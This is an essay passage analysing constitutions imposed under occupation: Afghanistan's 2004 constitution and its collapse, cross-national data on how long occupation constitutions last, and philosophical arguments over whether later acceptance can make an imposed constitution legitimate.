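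When the Islamist commanders saw they would lose this argument, they pressed for more Islamic law instead. Foreign diplomats told them the constitution must not make sharia the law of the country. The two sides agreed to ban laws contrary to the "beliefs and provisions" of Islam, a stricter rule than the 1964 wording. Women delegates won an explicit guarantee of equal rights and about a quarter of the seats in the lower house. Uzbek delegates wanted elected governors, but got only official status for their language in areas where most people speak it.

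Many delegates boycotted the votes on 1 January. The UN had threatened to stop paying for the meeting, and the leadership announced that 4 January would be the last day. The boycotters came back, and the chairman asked everyone who supported the text to stand. Most did, but the delegates never held a formal ballot on the whole constitution.

Duryea calls a constitution imposed if foreigners use their power to get content or procedures that serve their own interests, and she thinks Afghanistan's meets this test. But Rubin told her that people who were not involved had "grossly overstated" the American role. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The New Afghan Constitution*, which attacks the process, quotes Khalilzad as writing that Afghans had seized an opportunity "provided by the United States and its international partners".

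The evidence suggests that the Americans did more to help one Afghan side win than to dictate terms. Karzai and most Pashtun delegates wanted the strong presidency for their own reasons. But foreign governments paid the bills and set a rushed timetable, which favoured the people who already held power.

### The design

The president appointed the provincial governors and a third of the upper house, and he chose ministers and Supreme Court judges with parliament's approval. Thier argues that rulers in Kabul, even the Taliban, had almost always had to negotiate with local leaders. In 2004 the forces of Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek militia leader and adviser to Karzai, drove out the governor Kabul had sent to Faryab province.

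The constitution also promised district and city elections, but governments ignored these provisions, as Murtazashvili points out in *Democracy Denied*. This made reform harder too, because amendments needed the approval of a loya jirga that was to include the heads of the elected district councils, which were never formed.

In *The U.S. helped design Afghanistan's constitution. It was built to fail* (2021), Carey and Reynolds, who advised the State Department on Afghan institutions, argue that the presidential system and the method of electing parliament discouraged compromise. Under the election law, each province had several seats, but each voter could choose only one candidate, and parties could not run lists. The candidates with the most votes won the seats.

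Suppose that 100,000 people vote in a province with ten seats, and half of them support the same party. If 40,000 choose its most famous candidate and the other 10,000 divide equally among four colleagues, those four get 2,500 votes each. Fifteen independents who share the remaining 50,000 votes get about 3,300 each, so nine of them take seats and the party wins only one. All five of its candidates could have won if the party had been able to tell its supporters how to divide their votes, but new parties rarely can. Most politicians therefore ran alone, and the president had to win over members of parliament one by one. The parliaments elected under the 1964 constitution had also suffered from a lack of parties.

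The last-minute bargaining also left it unclear who could interpret the constitution. The delegates deleted the Supreme Court's explicit power to do so, and created a commission to oversee the constitution without defining the commission's powers. In 2007 the lower house voted to dismiss the foreign minister. Karzai asked the Supreme Court to rule on the vote, the court annulled it, and the lower house rejected the ruling.

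Parliament then passed a law, over Karzai's veto, that gave the new commission the power to interpret the constitution. The Supreme Court struck that power out of the law. Karzai nominated no commissioners until 2010, and the commission had all seven members for only two of its eleven years. Each side could therefore choose the interpretation that suited it and reject decisions against it.

Ten years after the constitution's adoption, Huq and Ginsburg credited it with modest successes in *What Can Constitutions Do?* (2014). Afghans also gained lively news media, and many more women entered politics.

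### Leaders bypass the constitution

In 2014 Ashraf Ghani and Abdullah Abdullah both claimed to have won the presidential election. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, brokered a deal that made Ghani president and Abdullah "chief executive", an office the constitution did not provide for. The two men promised to convene a loya jirga within two years to create the post of prime minister, but it never met.

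After the 2019 election, Ghani and Abdullah both took the presidential oath on the same day in March 2020. A second power-sharing deal followed in May. These agreements may have prevented fighting, but losing candidates learned from them that disputing a result could bring a share of power, especially if the Americans wanted a quick settlement. American guarantees had similarly encouraged Cuban parties to dispute elections a century earlier.

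The United States had meanwhile negotiated directly with the Taliban. Khalilzad, now the American envoy, signed an agreement with them in Doha on 29 February 2020. The United States promised to withdraw all foreign troops within fourteen months. The Taliban promised to stop groups such as al-Qaeda from using Afghan territory against the United States and its allies, and to start talks with other Afghans. The Afghan government did not take part, although the agreement provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners it held.

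The Doha agreement also referred to a new Islamic government that would follow a settlement, so it treated the existing system as temporary. In June 2020, Pasarlay and Mobasher wrote in *Electoral Crises, Peace Process with Taliban and Constitutional Reform in Afghanistan* that the coming talks would apparently have no red lines, and they urged the republic's divided leaders to defend its democratic values together. The talks opened that September and soon stalled.

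### The collapse and Taliban rule

President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that the remaining American troops would leave. Between 6 and 15 August the Taliban took nearly every provincial capital, many of them after local commanders surrendered or made deals, and then entered Kabul. Ghani fled to the United Arab Emirates. His first vice-president, Amrullah Saleh, declared himself caretaker president under the constitution, but he controlled almost no territory beyond the Panjshir valley, and the Taliban took most of that in September.

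The Taliban formed an all-male caretaker government. Their acting justice minister said that they would temporarily use the 1964 constitution, except where it conflicted with Islamic law. The delegates at Bonn had also chosen that constitution as a stopgap. The Taliban have shown little sign of applying it, and they rule through the decrees of their supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, who answers to no elected body. In 2022 they abolished the commission that oversaw the 2004 constitution, and in 2023 they banned political parties.

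The Taliban have barred girls from secondary school and women from universities and most jobs. A morality law of August 2024 requires women to cover their faces in public. Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government, in July 2025. At the start of 2026 Afghanistan still had no constitution or elections.

### Why it failed

Several scholars mainly blame the constitution's design. Hussaini (2022), in *Constitutional Design as the Primary Cause of a Political Tragedy*, argues that it made the presidency "the only prize worth winning" in a country of minorities. Murtazashvili (2022), in *The Collapse of Afghanistan*, thinks citizens lost trust in their government and would not fight for it because centralised institutions gave them no meaningful way to oversee it.

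Shamshad Pasarlay, a scholar of Afghan constitutional law, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Fatal Non-Evolution* (2021) that Afghanistan needed a strong centre in 2004 to hold the country together, and that the constitution's designers expected later governments to share power with the regions. Karzai had said at the end of the loya jirga that Afghans could change the system in five or ten years. Pasarlay blames the collapse on the insurgency, corruption and leaders who refused to make those changes. His defence of the constitution is only partly convincing, because it left reform to presidents who would lose power by it.

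The Taliban were absent from Bonn, so their enemies wrote the constitution. A 2020 study that Duryea cites found that the Taliban objected to their exclusion at least as much as to any particular provision. But nobody knows whether they would have accepted a place in 2001, or respected an election they lost. They were defeated and hunted, unlike the Sunni Arab politicians who joined Iraq's drafting committee late, and their leaders wanted to restore their own regime.

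Dependence on foreign troops and money explains the timing best. The government survived seventeen years of bad design and Taliban hostility, then fell within weeks when the Americans withdrew the aircraft and contractors on which its army relied. Foreign grants paid for about three-quarters of public spending. According to Democracy Digest's account of her essay, Murtazashvili holds that the government answered to donors and not to Afghan society, which made corruption possible. Officials who owed their posts to Kabul, and commanders who often stole their soldiers' pay, had little reason to risk their lives for the system once the money was about to stop.

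Roughly 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police officers had died in the war, so unwillingness to fight does not by itself explain the collapse. In August 2021, each commander had to guess whether the others would keep fighting, and the Doha agreement and the American departure gave him good reason to expect that they would not. A better constitution could hardly have stopped the Taliban's advance, but it might have given more provinces a government of their own to defend and left some institutions in place after the president fled.

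### The five questions

1. **Who drafted the text?** Two commissions that Karzai appointed, with UN help and foreign advisers. Karzai's inner circle then changed the system of government.
2. **What could nobody on the receiving side negotiate?** Diplomats ruled out making sharia the law of the country, and insisted on formal equality for women. The strong presidency was open to debate, but its opponents had little chance of removing it.
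3. **Who could refuse, and at what cost?** The delegates could, at the risk of losing foreign support and reopening the conflict among the armed factions. The Taliban had no part in the decision.
4. **Who ratified it?** A loya jirga of 502 delegates did, by standing up, without a formal ballot or a referendum.
5. **How easily could the people change it later?** An amendment needed two-thirds of a loya jirga that the president had to convene and that never had its full membership. None passed.

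## Do constitutions written under occupation last, and why did Japan and West Germany fare better?

Afghanistan's constitution collapsed as the foreign troops left, while Japan's has stayed in force for about eighty years. To find out which outcome is more common, Elkins and colleagues built the main dataset on occupation constitutions. They read the histories of about 1,600 disputes between states that might have led to an occupation and found 107 occupations in 59 countries since 1816.

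Only 26 of those occupations produced a new constitution, but some produced several, for a total of 42. Thirty were written during the occupation and 12 within three years of its end. The Soviet Union (listed as Russia) was the main occupier in 14 cases, the United States in nine and France in eight. The dataset leaves out colonies, UN administrations, occupations of only part of a country and territories that were not independent beforehand. It therefore includes Haiti, Japan, Iraq and Afghanistan but not Cuba, East Timor or Kosovo.

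### How long they last

Elkins and colleagues estimate the life expectancy of an occupation constitution at about thirteen years, compared with about seventeen for all constitutions. *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) excludes the years when the occupier was still present and gives an estimate of only five years.

They also say that half of the constitutions that outlived an occupation disappeared within two years, but their own table shows a lower share. Of the 26 constitutions it lists as in force at some point after the occupation, eight had lasted two years or less by 2005, including Iraq's, which was only months old. The claim is closer to the truth for the 14 constitutions that were already in force when the occupiers left, six of which were gone within two years.

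Lifespans varied widely around the averages. By 2005, 23 of the 42 constitutions had lasted seven years or less, and seven had lasted forty or more. Two of those seven were the communist constitutions of Poland and Hungary, which Soviet power kept in place for four decades. A long life therefore doesn't show that a constitution worked well or that people wanted it.

### Problems with the data

The data stop in 2005, so the table gives Iraq's constitution one year and Afghanistan's two. Iraq's has now lasted two decades, and Afghanistan's lasted seventeen years. Both have lasted longer than the average occupation constitution, although Afghanistan's was not a success.

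West Germany is missing from the table. The essay does not explain why, but it is probably because its rules require a country to have been an independent state before the occupation, and the Federal Republic was founded during one. The table therefore lacks one of the two cases usually cited as successes. Adding it would raise the simple average of the lifespans by about a year.

Other entries probably don't belong in the table. Mexico's 1867 constitution was its own 1857 constitution, which Benito Juárez's republicans restored after defeating the emperor France had installed. Turkish nationalists wrote the 1924 constitution after they had driven out foreign armies. Both lasted for decades, and removing them would lower the average slightly more than adding West Germany would raise it. The table also contains factual errors. It lists Bolivia as Paraguay's occupier after the war of the 1860s,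 although the occupier was mainly Brazil, and it dates the end of Turkey's occupation to 1945, although the Allies left Istanbul in 1923.

A more basic problem is that occupied countries have usually just lost a war, and Elkins and colleagues estimate that defeat makes a new constitution about 50 per cent more likely whether or not an occupation follows. Many of these countries were also poor or bitterly divided. The four-year gap between occupation constitutions and others may therefore reflect defeat and its causes, and the figures can't show how much of it comes from foreign imposition. A fairer test would compare occupied countries with countries that lost wars but wrote their next constitution without an occupier.

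### Do occupiers copy their own constitutions?

Elkins and colleagues also tested whether occupiers export their own rules. They recorded which of 92 rights each constitution contains and scored how closely each pair of constitutions matched. Japan's 1946 constitution was closer to the Meiji Constitution it replaced than to any of the other 62 texts in the comparison, and the American constitution was the sixth closest. In the comparison for Iraq, the American constitution ranked 176th of 191. Most of the texts closest to Iraq's came from Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia.

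The rankings look plausible, but the scores behind them can't be right as described. The measure runs from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect disagreement, and the essay reports an average of −0.35 across pairs drawn from 565 constitutions. But two constitutions that are both the opposite of a third must be like each other, so the average across hundreds of texts can hardly fall below zero. The published numbers may be on some other scale.

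The coding may also exaggerate how similar Japan's two constitutions are, because it counts a heavily restricted right to free speech the same as a strong one. The Meiji constitution granted most of its rights only within the limits of the law, so parliament could restrict them. A list of rights also leaves out the most important change of 1946, which moved sovereignty from the emperor to the people.

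The shorter essay uses a simpler measure, the share of 112 topics that two constitutions both cover or both ignore. Unrelated pairs agree on 70 per cent of topics on average, and occupation constitutions agree with the occupier's on 75 per cent. Elkins and colleagues had not yet tested whether chance could explain that difference. On this measure, the Meiji Constitution is only the eighth closest to Japan's present one. Of all the occupation constitutions, Afghanistan's 2004 constitution is the least similar to its occupier's, the American one.

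Occupiers, then, rarely copy their own constitutions. Saunders objects that similarity is a poor measure of imposition because it doesn't capture the power relations a constitution creates. In Haiti's 1918 constitution, for example, the clause that mattered most to the Americans, on foreign ownership of land, had no model in the US constitution. Elkins and colleagues partly concede her point when they suggest that an occupier may do best to insist on only a few crucial provisions.

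### Does regime change from outside produce democracy?

Other studies examine what happens when one state overthrows another's government, whether or not a new constitution follows. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes 2013) covers seventy such cases in the twentieth century. On average, the countries became no more democratic than similar countries that had kept their governments. Measures such as sponsoring elections did not help unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government.

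*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, adds that democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and that the United States did no better than other democracies. Removing a leader and leaving his institutions in place worked worst. The Allies successfully restored elected governments in France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1944 and 1945, but those governments had existed before the war, so these cases are weak evidence about whether outsiders can create democracy where there was none.

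Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, explains how much the results depend on the method. Downes and Monten's full dataset covers 107 regime changes since 1816, all cases in which a foreign power removed the leader. The figure matches the number of occupations, also 107, only by coincidence. In the raw data, efforts to build democratic institutions go together with more democracy. The link weakens when Downes and Monten compare each country with similar ones that had no intervention. If there were no real effect, a link at least that strong would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

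Matching is the right approach, because interveners may choose unusually hard cases. But a weak positive result does not prove that institution-building fails. Peceny also points out that the dataset omits Bosnia and the countries that became democracies after UN missions, and that including them would make intervention look better. The dataset also omits failed attempts to overthrow governments, such as American support for rebels in Angola, and including those would make intervention look worse. He expects the two omissions to balance out but says nobody can be sure.

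The findings on violence are bleaker. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 per cent of countries that went through foreign-imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. That figure has no comparison group, and countries that attract invaders may already be unstable. E-International Relations reports that a study by Goran Peic and Dan Reiter, which does make a comparison, found that regime change after a war between states makes civil war eight times more likely. It also refers readers to Enterline and Greig's *Perfect Storms?* (2008), which examines instability in imposed political systems with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind.

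*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023), the most recent large study, covers two centuries of regime change. It finds that civil wars and violent removals of leaders became more common afterwards, while conflict between the intervening state and its target did not fall. Downes offers two explanations. The defeated army may fall apart and send thousands of armed men into the countryside, as happened in Iraq after the occupiers disbanded the army. The new leader also has to please both a foreign patron and his own people, who usually want different things. Hamid Karzai, who owed his position partly to the Americans, later sent their government "my anger, my extreme anger", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of such interventions.

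### Does the degree of imposition explain how long a constitution lasts?

The table shows the five questions alongside the number of years each constitution has lasted, counted from the date in the first column to its end, or to 2026 if it is still in force.

| Constitution | Who drafted it? | What could nobody negotiate? | Who could refuse? | Who ratified it? | How easily could people change it? | Years |
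|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (1946) | American officers, with Japanese changes | The emperor's loss of power; renouncing war | The cabinet, at some risk to the emperor | Both houses of the Diet | Two-thirds of each house and a referendum; never done | 80 |
| West Germany (1949) | German politicians, under Allied pressure | Democracy, federalism, Allied reserved powers | The Parliamentary Council, at the cost of delay | Ten state parliaments | Allied consent until 1955; amended often | 77 |
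| Jamaica (1962) | Local parties and London lawyers | Little | Party leaders, at the cost of delay | The British government | Key clauses need opposition support, a referendum or both | 64 |
| Chile (1980) | Conservative lawyers, then the junta | Pinochet's term; appointed senators | Voters, but the junta would have stayed | Voters, with no electoral rolls | Only with the right's consent | 46 |
| Turkey (1982) | The generals and their chosen assembly | Evren's presidency | Voters, but the generals would have stayed | Voters, with no opposing campaign | A large majority in parliament; amended often | 44 |
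| Bosnia (1995) | Mostly American lawyers | Two entities and three peoples | The leaders, at the risk of more war | The leaders who signed the peace | Ethnic vetoes; amended once | 31 |
| East Timor (2002) | An elected assembly | The UN's procedure and timetable | The assembly, at the cost of delay | The assembly | Two-thirds of parliament | 24 |
| Iraq (2005) | Shia and Kurdish party leaders | Federalism, for the Sunni Arabs | Voters in any three provinces | Voters | A referendum and a regional veto; never done | 21 |
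| Kosovo (2008) | A local commission with foreign advisers | Ahtisaari's terms | The assembly, at the risk of losing Western support | The assembly | A minority veto | 18 |
| Myanmar (2008) | Bodies the army selected | The army's seats and veto | Voters, but the junta would have stayed | Voters, days after a cyclone | Only with officers' votes | 18 |
| Afghanistan (2004) | Appointed commissions, then Karzai's circle | No sharia state; formal equality for women | Delegates, at the risk of losing foreign support | A loya jirga | A loya jirga that never had its full membership | 17 (ended 2021) |
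| Haiti (1918) | American officials | Foreign ownership of land | The legislature, which the president dissolved | A plebiscite with few voters | Only with American approval | 14 (ended 1932) |
| Thailand (2017) | A committee the junta appointed | The appointed senate | Voters, but the junta would have stayed | Voters, with campaigning restricted | A third of senators must agree | 9 |

The table gives no sign that lighter imposition makes a constitution last longer. Foreigners drafted the constitution at the top, one in the middle and one near the bottom. Japan and West Germany never held a referendum, while Haiti and Iraq did. Some constitutions that have lasted for decades are easy to amend, and others are nearly impossible to amend. Myanmar's survives because the army enforces it. However, several of the constitutions are too young to judge, and these thirteen are well-known cases, not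 a representative sample.

### Why Japan and West Germany differed from Iraq and Afghanistan

The occupier's aims mattered. East Germany shared West Germany's history, its defeat and much of its industrial tradition, but the Soviet Union occupied it and it became a dictatorship. Favourable conditions in a country are therefore not enough. But the United States also wanted elected governments in Iraq and Afghanistan, so its aims can't explain why those countries turned out differently from Japan and West Germany.

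The Belfer Center's brief gives most weight to industrial economies and to populations with little ethnic or linguistic division. Income in 1945 can't explain the difference, since bombing had ruined Japan and Germany and people were hungry, but both countries still had skilled workers, managers and officials. In Japan the Americans governed through the existing ministries, and courts and schools kept working. Iraq also had a substantial state in 2003, although war and sanctions had weakened it, and the occupiers dismantled part of it. Afghanistan had very few trained people or working institutions left after more than twenty years of war.

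Earlier experience of parliaments helped Japan and West Germany because it left them with parties and politicians who knew how to bargain. Germany had been a democracy until 1933, and party governments had run Japan for part of the 1920s. Iraq and Afghanistan had elected parliaments in the mid-twentieth century, but few of their former members were still active, and the Afghan parliaments never had strong parties.

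Elkins and colleagues add that total defeat left an "ideological vacuum" in Japan that liberal ideas could fill, whereas religious movements in Iraq were ready to replace Saddam's ideology. They also blame oil, which gave Iraqi factions something valuable to fight over.

Italy and Austria provide further tests, since both were dictatorships before the war and became lasting democracies after it. Italy changed sides in 1943. In June 1946 Italians voted to become a republic and elected an assembly, which approved a constitution the following year by 453 votes to 62. The Allies did not write it. In 1945 Austria's politicians brought back the country's 1920 constitution, as amended in 1929. They kept it through ten years of occupation by four powers, and it is still in force.

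Neither Italy nor Austria went through what Japan did. The Allies had officially described Austria as a victim of Nazi Germany, and Italy ended the war fighting on their side. Total defeat therefore can't be necessary for a constitution to last. Foreign authorship also seems to have made little difference, because Japan, West Germany, Italy and Austria had very different amounts of it and all four constitutions lasted.

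Another popular explanation is a shared outside threat. The Cato Institute cites the political scientist David Edelstein, who argues that people tolerate an occupier if they think it protects them from a worse enemy, and that the threat also keeps the occupier committed. The Soviet Union was that enemy for most West Germans and many Japanese. But the explanation fits Italy poorly, because the Communists who helped write its constitution were friendly to the Soviet Union. In Iraq, the neighbour that many Sunnis feared most was Iran, which had sheltered some of the Shia parties.

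South Korea's history is a reason to doubt explanations that rely on either a common enemy or a homogeneous population. It had both after 1948, as well as American troops and money, yet it spent most of the next four decades under authoritarian rule. Korea had been a Japanese colony until 1945 and had no experience of governing itself through a parliament.

Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions tend to be shorter-lived in ethnically divided countries, although they mention India as an important exception. They also argue that Japan's nineteenth-century governments partly created its homogeneity by turning people from rival domains into Japanese citizens. Austria was divided politically, and its Socialists and conservatives fought a short civil war in 1934, but they governed together for two decades after 1945.

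The Austrian parties succeeded partly because both took part in the new system from the beginning. This may be the clearest contrast with Iraq, where most Sunni Arabs missed the election of the drafting assembly, and with Afghanistan, where nobody invited the Taliban to take part. The postwar occupiers banned the Nazi party, tried its leaders and barred many Japanese politicians from office, but most people who had supported the old governments could soon vote and return to their jobs. In Iraq, the occupation authority dismissed tens of thousands of members of the former ruling party and disbanded the army, which left both groups with little stake in the new state.

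James Dobbins and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, instead think the most important factor is the level of effort, measured in time, troops and money, according to the Cato Institute. Troop numbers and spending don't fit this explanation well. The United States had about five or six soldiers for every thousand people in Japan at the end of 1945, roughly what it and its allies later had in Iraq. By 2014, it had spent more on rebuilding Afghanistan than on the Marshall Plan, adjusted for inflation. Time fits better, since American troops never left Japan or West Germany. But it was easy for foreign troops to stay where few people attacked them, so their long presence was partly a result of success.

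These explanations overlap too much for a handful of cases to separate them. The successful countries had nearly all the advantages, while Afghanistan had almost none. The best-supported conclusion is that occupiers succeeded where a working administration and experienced political parties already existed, and where the main rival parties could take part. Iraq had a working administration to some degree, but its occupiers dismantled part of it.

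### Can others repeat what the Allies did in 1945?

Saunders objects to using Japan and West Germany as models. She argues that scholars and international institutions have turned constitution-making into a technique, with its own experts, guidelines and procedures, and have used the postwar cases to defend it. Her main example is Mattias Kumm, a constitutional theorist who describes the United States of the 1940s as a "revolutionary agent" that helped end empires. On this view, later constitutions failed because people applied a sound method badly.

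Saunders thinks this history leaves out the economy. Franz Neumann, a German Jewish lawyer who fled to the United States, argued during the war that removing the Nazi party would not be enough. He held that large industrial firms had driven Germany's expansion, so the Allies would also have to break the firms' power. Later accounts of postwar constitution-making concentrated on written texts, drafting procedures and public approval. Saunders traces the neglect of economic questions in today's constitution-making partly to this narrower view.

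Her criticism is persuasive about how institutions use the two cases but less fair to Elkins and colleagues, whom she names as an early example of this approach. They mainly measure written texts, but they conclude that the decisive factors lie in the society living under the constitution, and that the planners of the Iraq war ignored the lessons of Japan. Toby Dodge makes a related complaint in *Intervention and dreams of exogenous statebuilding*, arguing that the occupiers of Afghanistan and Iraq applied one universal template to two very different countries and produced states that were "fierce but weak".

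## Can later acceptance make an imposed constitution legitimate?

A constitution may last for decades because people value it, because an army protects it, or because its opponents cannot agree on a replacement, so its age doesn't show whether it is legitimate. People who disagree about a constitution's legitimacy usually disagree about whether its authority comes from those who made it, from its content, or from its acceptance by those who live under it.

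Harel and Shinar sort claims about a constitution's legitimacy into two groups. On a representational view, a constitution binds people because it is their own. On a reason-based view, it binds them because it is just or works well. Representational views can be "conventionalist," where the constitution expresses what the people want, or "naturalist," where it expresses what the nation supposedly is. Harel and Shinar mainly describe what people believe about their constitutions, not which beliefs are right. Under their classification, people who judge a constitution by its founding and people who look to later acceptance both want it to belong to its people, but they disagree about when that has to happen.

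### Only the people can make a constitution

According to the argument from origin, only the people who will live under a constitution have the authority (constituent power) to make it, and nobody can use that authority for them without their permission. Later elections, court rulings and amendments can't make up for missing permission, because they all depend on powers the constitution created. An imposed constitution therefore remains defective until the people replace it with one of their own.

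Preuss, who separates freeing a people from writing its constitution, supports the first part of this argument. He thinks constitutions presuppose people who are politically of age, so outsiders cannot justify writing one for people who have never been free by claiming that such people, like children, cannot judge what they need. Outsiders who impose a democratic constitution treat its future citizens as children, even though the constitution presupposes that they are adults. But Preuss does not accept the full argument, since he calls a founding by a free people the ideal case and does not rule out others.

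The argument that a constitution needs a people's own act to be legitimate also creates a problem for old constitutions. Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and no living American ratified the United States Constitution. Even at the time, only some white men did. *Are Constitutions Legitimate?* points out that written constitutions usually take important moral and political decisions away from ordinary majorities, so each generation inherits limits it did not choose. If the living must have acted themselves, every old constitution has lost its authority. If their ancestors' act is enough, the argument's defenders must explain why ancestors can bind the living but General MacArthur cannot.

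The best explanation is that ancestors belonged to the same political community and answered to it, while an occupier answers to voters elsewhere. This is a good reason why the Japanese rather than the Americans should have written Japan's constitution, but it doesn't rule out later generations of Japanese adopting it.

*Looking beyond the constituent power theory* (2023) argues that the theory does not fit most modern constitution-making and is easy to use in defence of authoritarian results. Hungary's present constitution, which its parliament adopted in 2011, is an example. Harel and Shinar do not consider the drafting inclusive or transparent. In 2016 Hungary's constitutional court, which the government had packed, held that the constitution "merely acknowledged" a constitutional identity that already existed. A government that claims to express such an identity has little need to consult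 citizens.

### A just constitution binds people whoever wrote it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. His essay *On the Authority and Interpretation of Constitutions* applies a similar approach to constitutions. People need common rules for choosing governments, making laws and settling disputes. Moral reasoning rules out some systems but leaves more than one acceptable, since a country can be just with a president or a prime minister, and with one chamber or two. People therefore have good reason to follow a decent system that is already in force. Raz concluded that, as long as its content stays within moral limits, an old constitution is binding because the country's institutions practise it, not because of who wrote it.

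Traffic rules work this way. American forces made Okinawa drive on the right after 1945, and until Japan changed the rule in 1978, drivers there had good reason to keep right no matter who had chosen the side.

Constitutions involve more disputed choices than traffic rules do, so critics ask who decides whether the text is just. The Americans who wrote Haiti's 1918 constitution could cite its jury trials and free press while they opened the country's land to foreign buyers. The argument also seems to permit too much, because any state with a good constitution might claim a right to install it elsewhere.

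Raz's argument can answer both objections, at least in part. A better foreign constitution has no authority in a country whose institutions don't practise it, so the argument gives people a reason to keep a decent constitution without giving outsiders a reason to impose one. If the constitution lets people change it, they can correct the judgment of whoever wrote it, so a rule that makes the imposer's choices permanent is a defect in the constitution's content.

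Harel and Shinar add that a people may want a constitution because it does not represent them. After 1945 many Germans had reason to distrust their country's recent values, and a text that expressed those values would have been worthless. The hope was that the nation would come to share the values in its constitution. Harel and Shinar compare this attitude to the story in Exodus in which the Israelites, in the traditional reading, promise to obey God's covenant before they have heard its terms. Such a promise is reasonable only if they are sure that the covenant's author is just, and few occupied peoples have had grounds for that much trust.

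They also ask why the constitutions of Germany, Japan and Bosnia are so stable when none of the three peoples properly endorsed them at the start, and suggest that people believe in the constitutions' content. That explains Bosnia poorly, because the ethnic vetoes already explain why its constitution hardly changes, and the European Court of Human Rights has found that parts of it discriminate.

### The people can adopt it afterwards

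If the main thing wrong with imposing a constitution is that the people did not consent, they may be able to supply that consent later. Contract law has a similar rule. In England and the United States, a person who signs a contract under an unlawful threat can usually cancel it. But if the threat ends and the victim carries on with the contract without protest, a court may hold that the victim has accepted it. Lindahl takes a similar view of constituent power, arguing that whether someone really spoke for a people depends on what that people does next.

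Harel and Shinar think that a constitution which people first accepted for its content can come to represent them, as the nation adopts the values written into it. They see a possible sign of this in German legal debate about the country's "constitutional identity". But they also observe that Germans traditionally leave arguments about the Basic Law to the Constitutional Court, whereas Americans fight over their constitution in everyday politics. German approval of the Basic Law may therefore partly reflect trust in the Court.

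This seems the most persuasive of the three views, provided that the constitution's content is decent enough to give people reason to accept it. A people that has freely accepted a constitution governs itself through it, and it would be odd to say that it still lives under foreign rule. But the contract rule applies only if the threat has ended and the victim had a real chance to get out of the contract. It is harder to know whether a whole population has had that chance than whether one person has.

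### Approval that the constitution produced

People who grow up under a constitution learn about it in schools run by the government it established, so their approval may show only that they were taught to approve.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams held in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that a state claiming authority over people owes each of them a justification beyond its power to coerce them. Sparta did not claim such authority over the helots, the people it had enslaved. In at least one period, its officials renewed a declaration of war on them when they took office. Williams added what he called the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

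Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, defends a similar condition as a rule about evidence. When rulers shape the beliefs by which people judge them, they become judges in their own case, so those beliefs are unreliable. In his example, the belief that "father knows best" is unreliable if a patriarchal family instilled it.

Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, whose work Rossi discusses, disagree. Following Max Weber, they think rule is legitimate if people see it as matching their values, even if the rulers helped form those values. They also argue that Williams cannot defend his principle without the kind of moral premise that his "realist" approach to politics was meant to avoid. Aytac (2022) finds a similar tension in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. These are problems for Williams's wider theory. People who do not share his realism can still keep the principle as a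 moral rule, and those who share Rossi's approach can treat it as a rule about evidence.

It is harder to say what "produced" means, and Williams admitted that this was the weak point. All political convictions have historical causes. He thought it naive to treat our own as products of reason alone, but he also thought knowing their causes gives us no reason to drop them. If approval didn't count because people had learned it at school, Americans' loyalty to their own constitution wouldn't count either.

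The way the order shaped people's views therefore matters. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes Williams's question of whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams asked whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Approval that depends on censorship would fail this test, but approval that people keep after hearing the critics might pass.

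East Germany's government controlled the schools and the press for forty years, yet its citizens abandoned the state within a year of the Berlin Wall's fall, which suggests that a state has limited power to create lasting loyalty. West German pride in political institutions grew over decades in a country with a free press, where people could compare what they had learned at school with how the system worked. This does not prove that their approval was independent of the system, but it is better evidence of acceptance than the enthusiasm a dictatorship officially reports.

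### Silence under rules that are hard to change

Most people never say whether they accept their constitution, and we cannot infer acceptance from their obedience. David Hume argued in 1748 that people do not consent to a government just by continuing to live in its country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and does not consent to the captain's authority by staying there, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

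Law thinks silence can mean more than this. He argues that where the people truly hold political power, they can and eventually will change or reject a constitution they do not support. This is a good reply to Hume's example, but it depends on how easy change is. A two-thirds rule lets a minority of legislators block changes that most legislators want. A majority that dislikes the constitution may also be unable to agree on a replacement, as Chile's two rejected drafts suggest.

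Silence is also weak evidence of acceptance if critics risk prison. Acceptance carries more weight where opponents can publish their case, win office and propose amendments, and where they follow the rules when they lose. The behaviour of people with the most cause to reject a constitution is more informative than average approval in a survey. Iraq's Sunni Arab parties, for example, had campaigned against the 2005 constitution, so their participation in elections under it is stronger evidence of acceptance than the support of the Kurdish parties that negotiated it.

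Requiring an explicit vote by every generation would be unreasonable, because almost no constitution would meet that standard. Judging consent therefore requires good indirect evidence, and a lack of public opposition is not enough by itself.

### The constitutions that failed

Nearly all the well-known examples of later acceptance come from constitutions that survived. Most constitutions written under occupation did not last long, so anyone who studies only Japan and West Germany will overestimate how often acceptance follows. Researchers can correct this statistical error by also counting the constitutions that failed.

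Using later acceptance to justify a policy of imposing constitutions also raises a moral problem, because it counts only the views of people for whom the policy went well. Suppose a powerful state imposes constitutions on ten countries, with the same care and information each time. Two come to value theirs, and eight fall into dictatorship or war. A survey in the two successful countries would find strong approval, but people there would be speaking only about their own case. The people of the other eight ran the same risk without having agreed to it, and many of those who suffered most would be dead and unable to answer a survey. Afghans today cannot endorse or reject the 2004 constitution as the law they live under, because it is no longer in force.

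If the Japanese have freely adopted their constitution, failures in Haiti or Afghanistan do not make it any less theirs. This supports the constitution's legitimacy today, but it does not show that the Americans were right to take the risk of imposing it.

### Legitimate now, justified then

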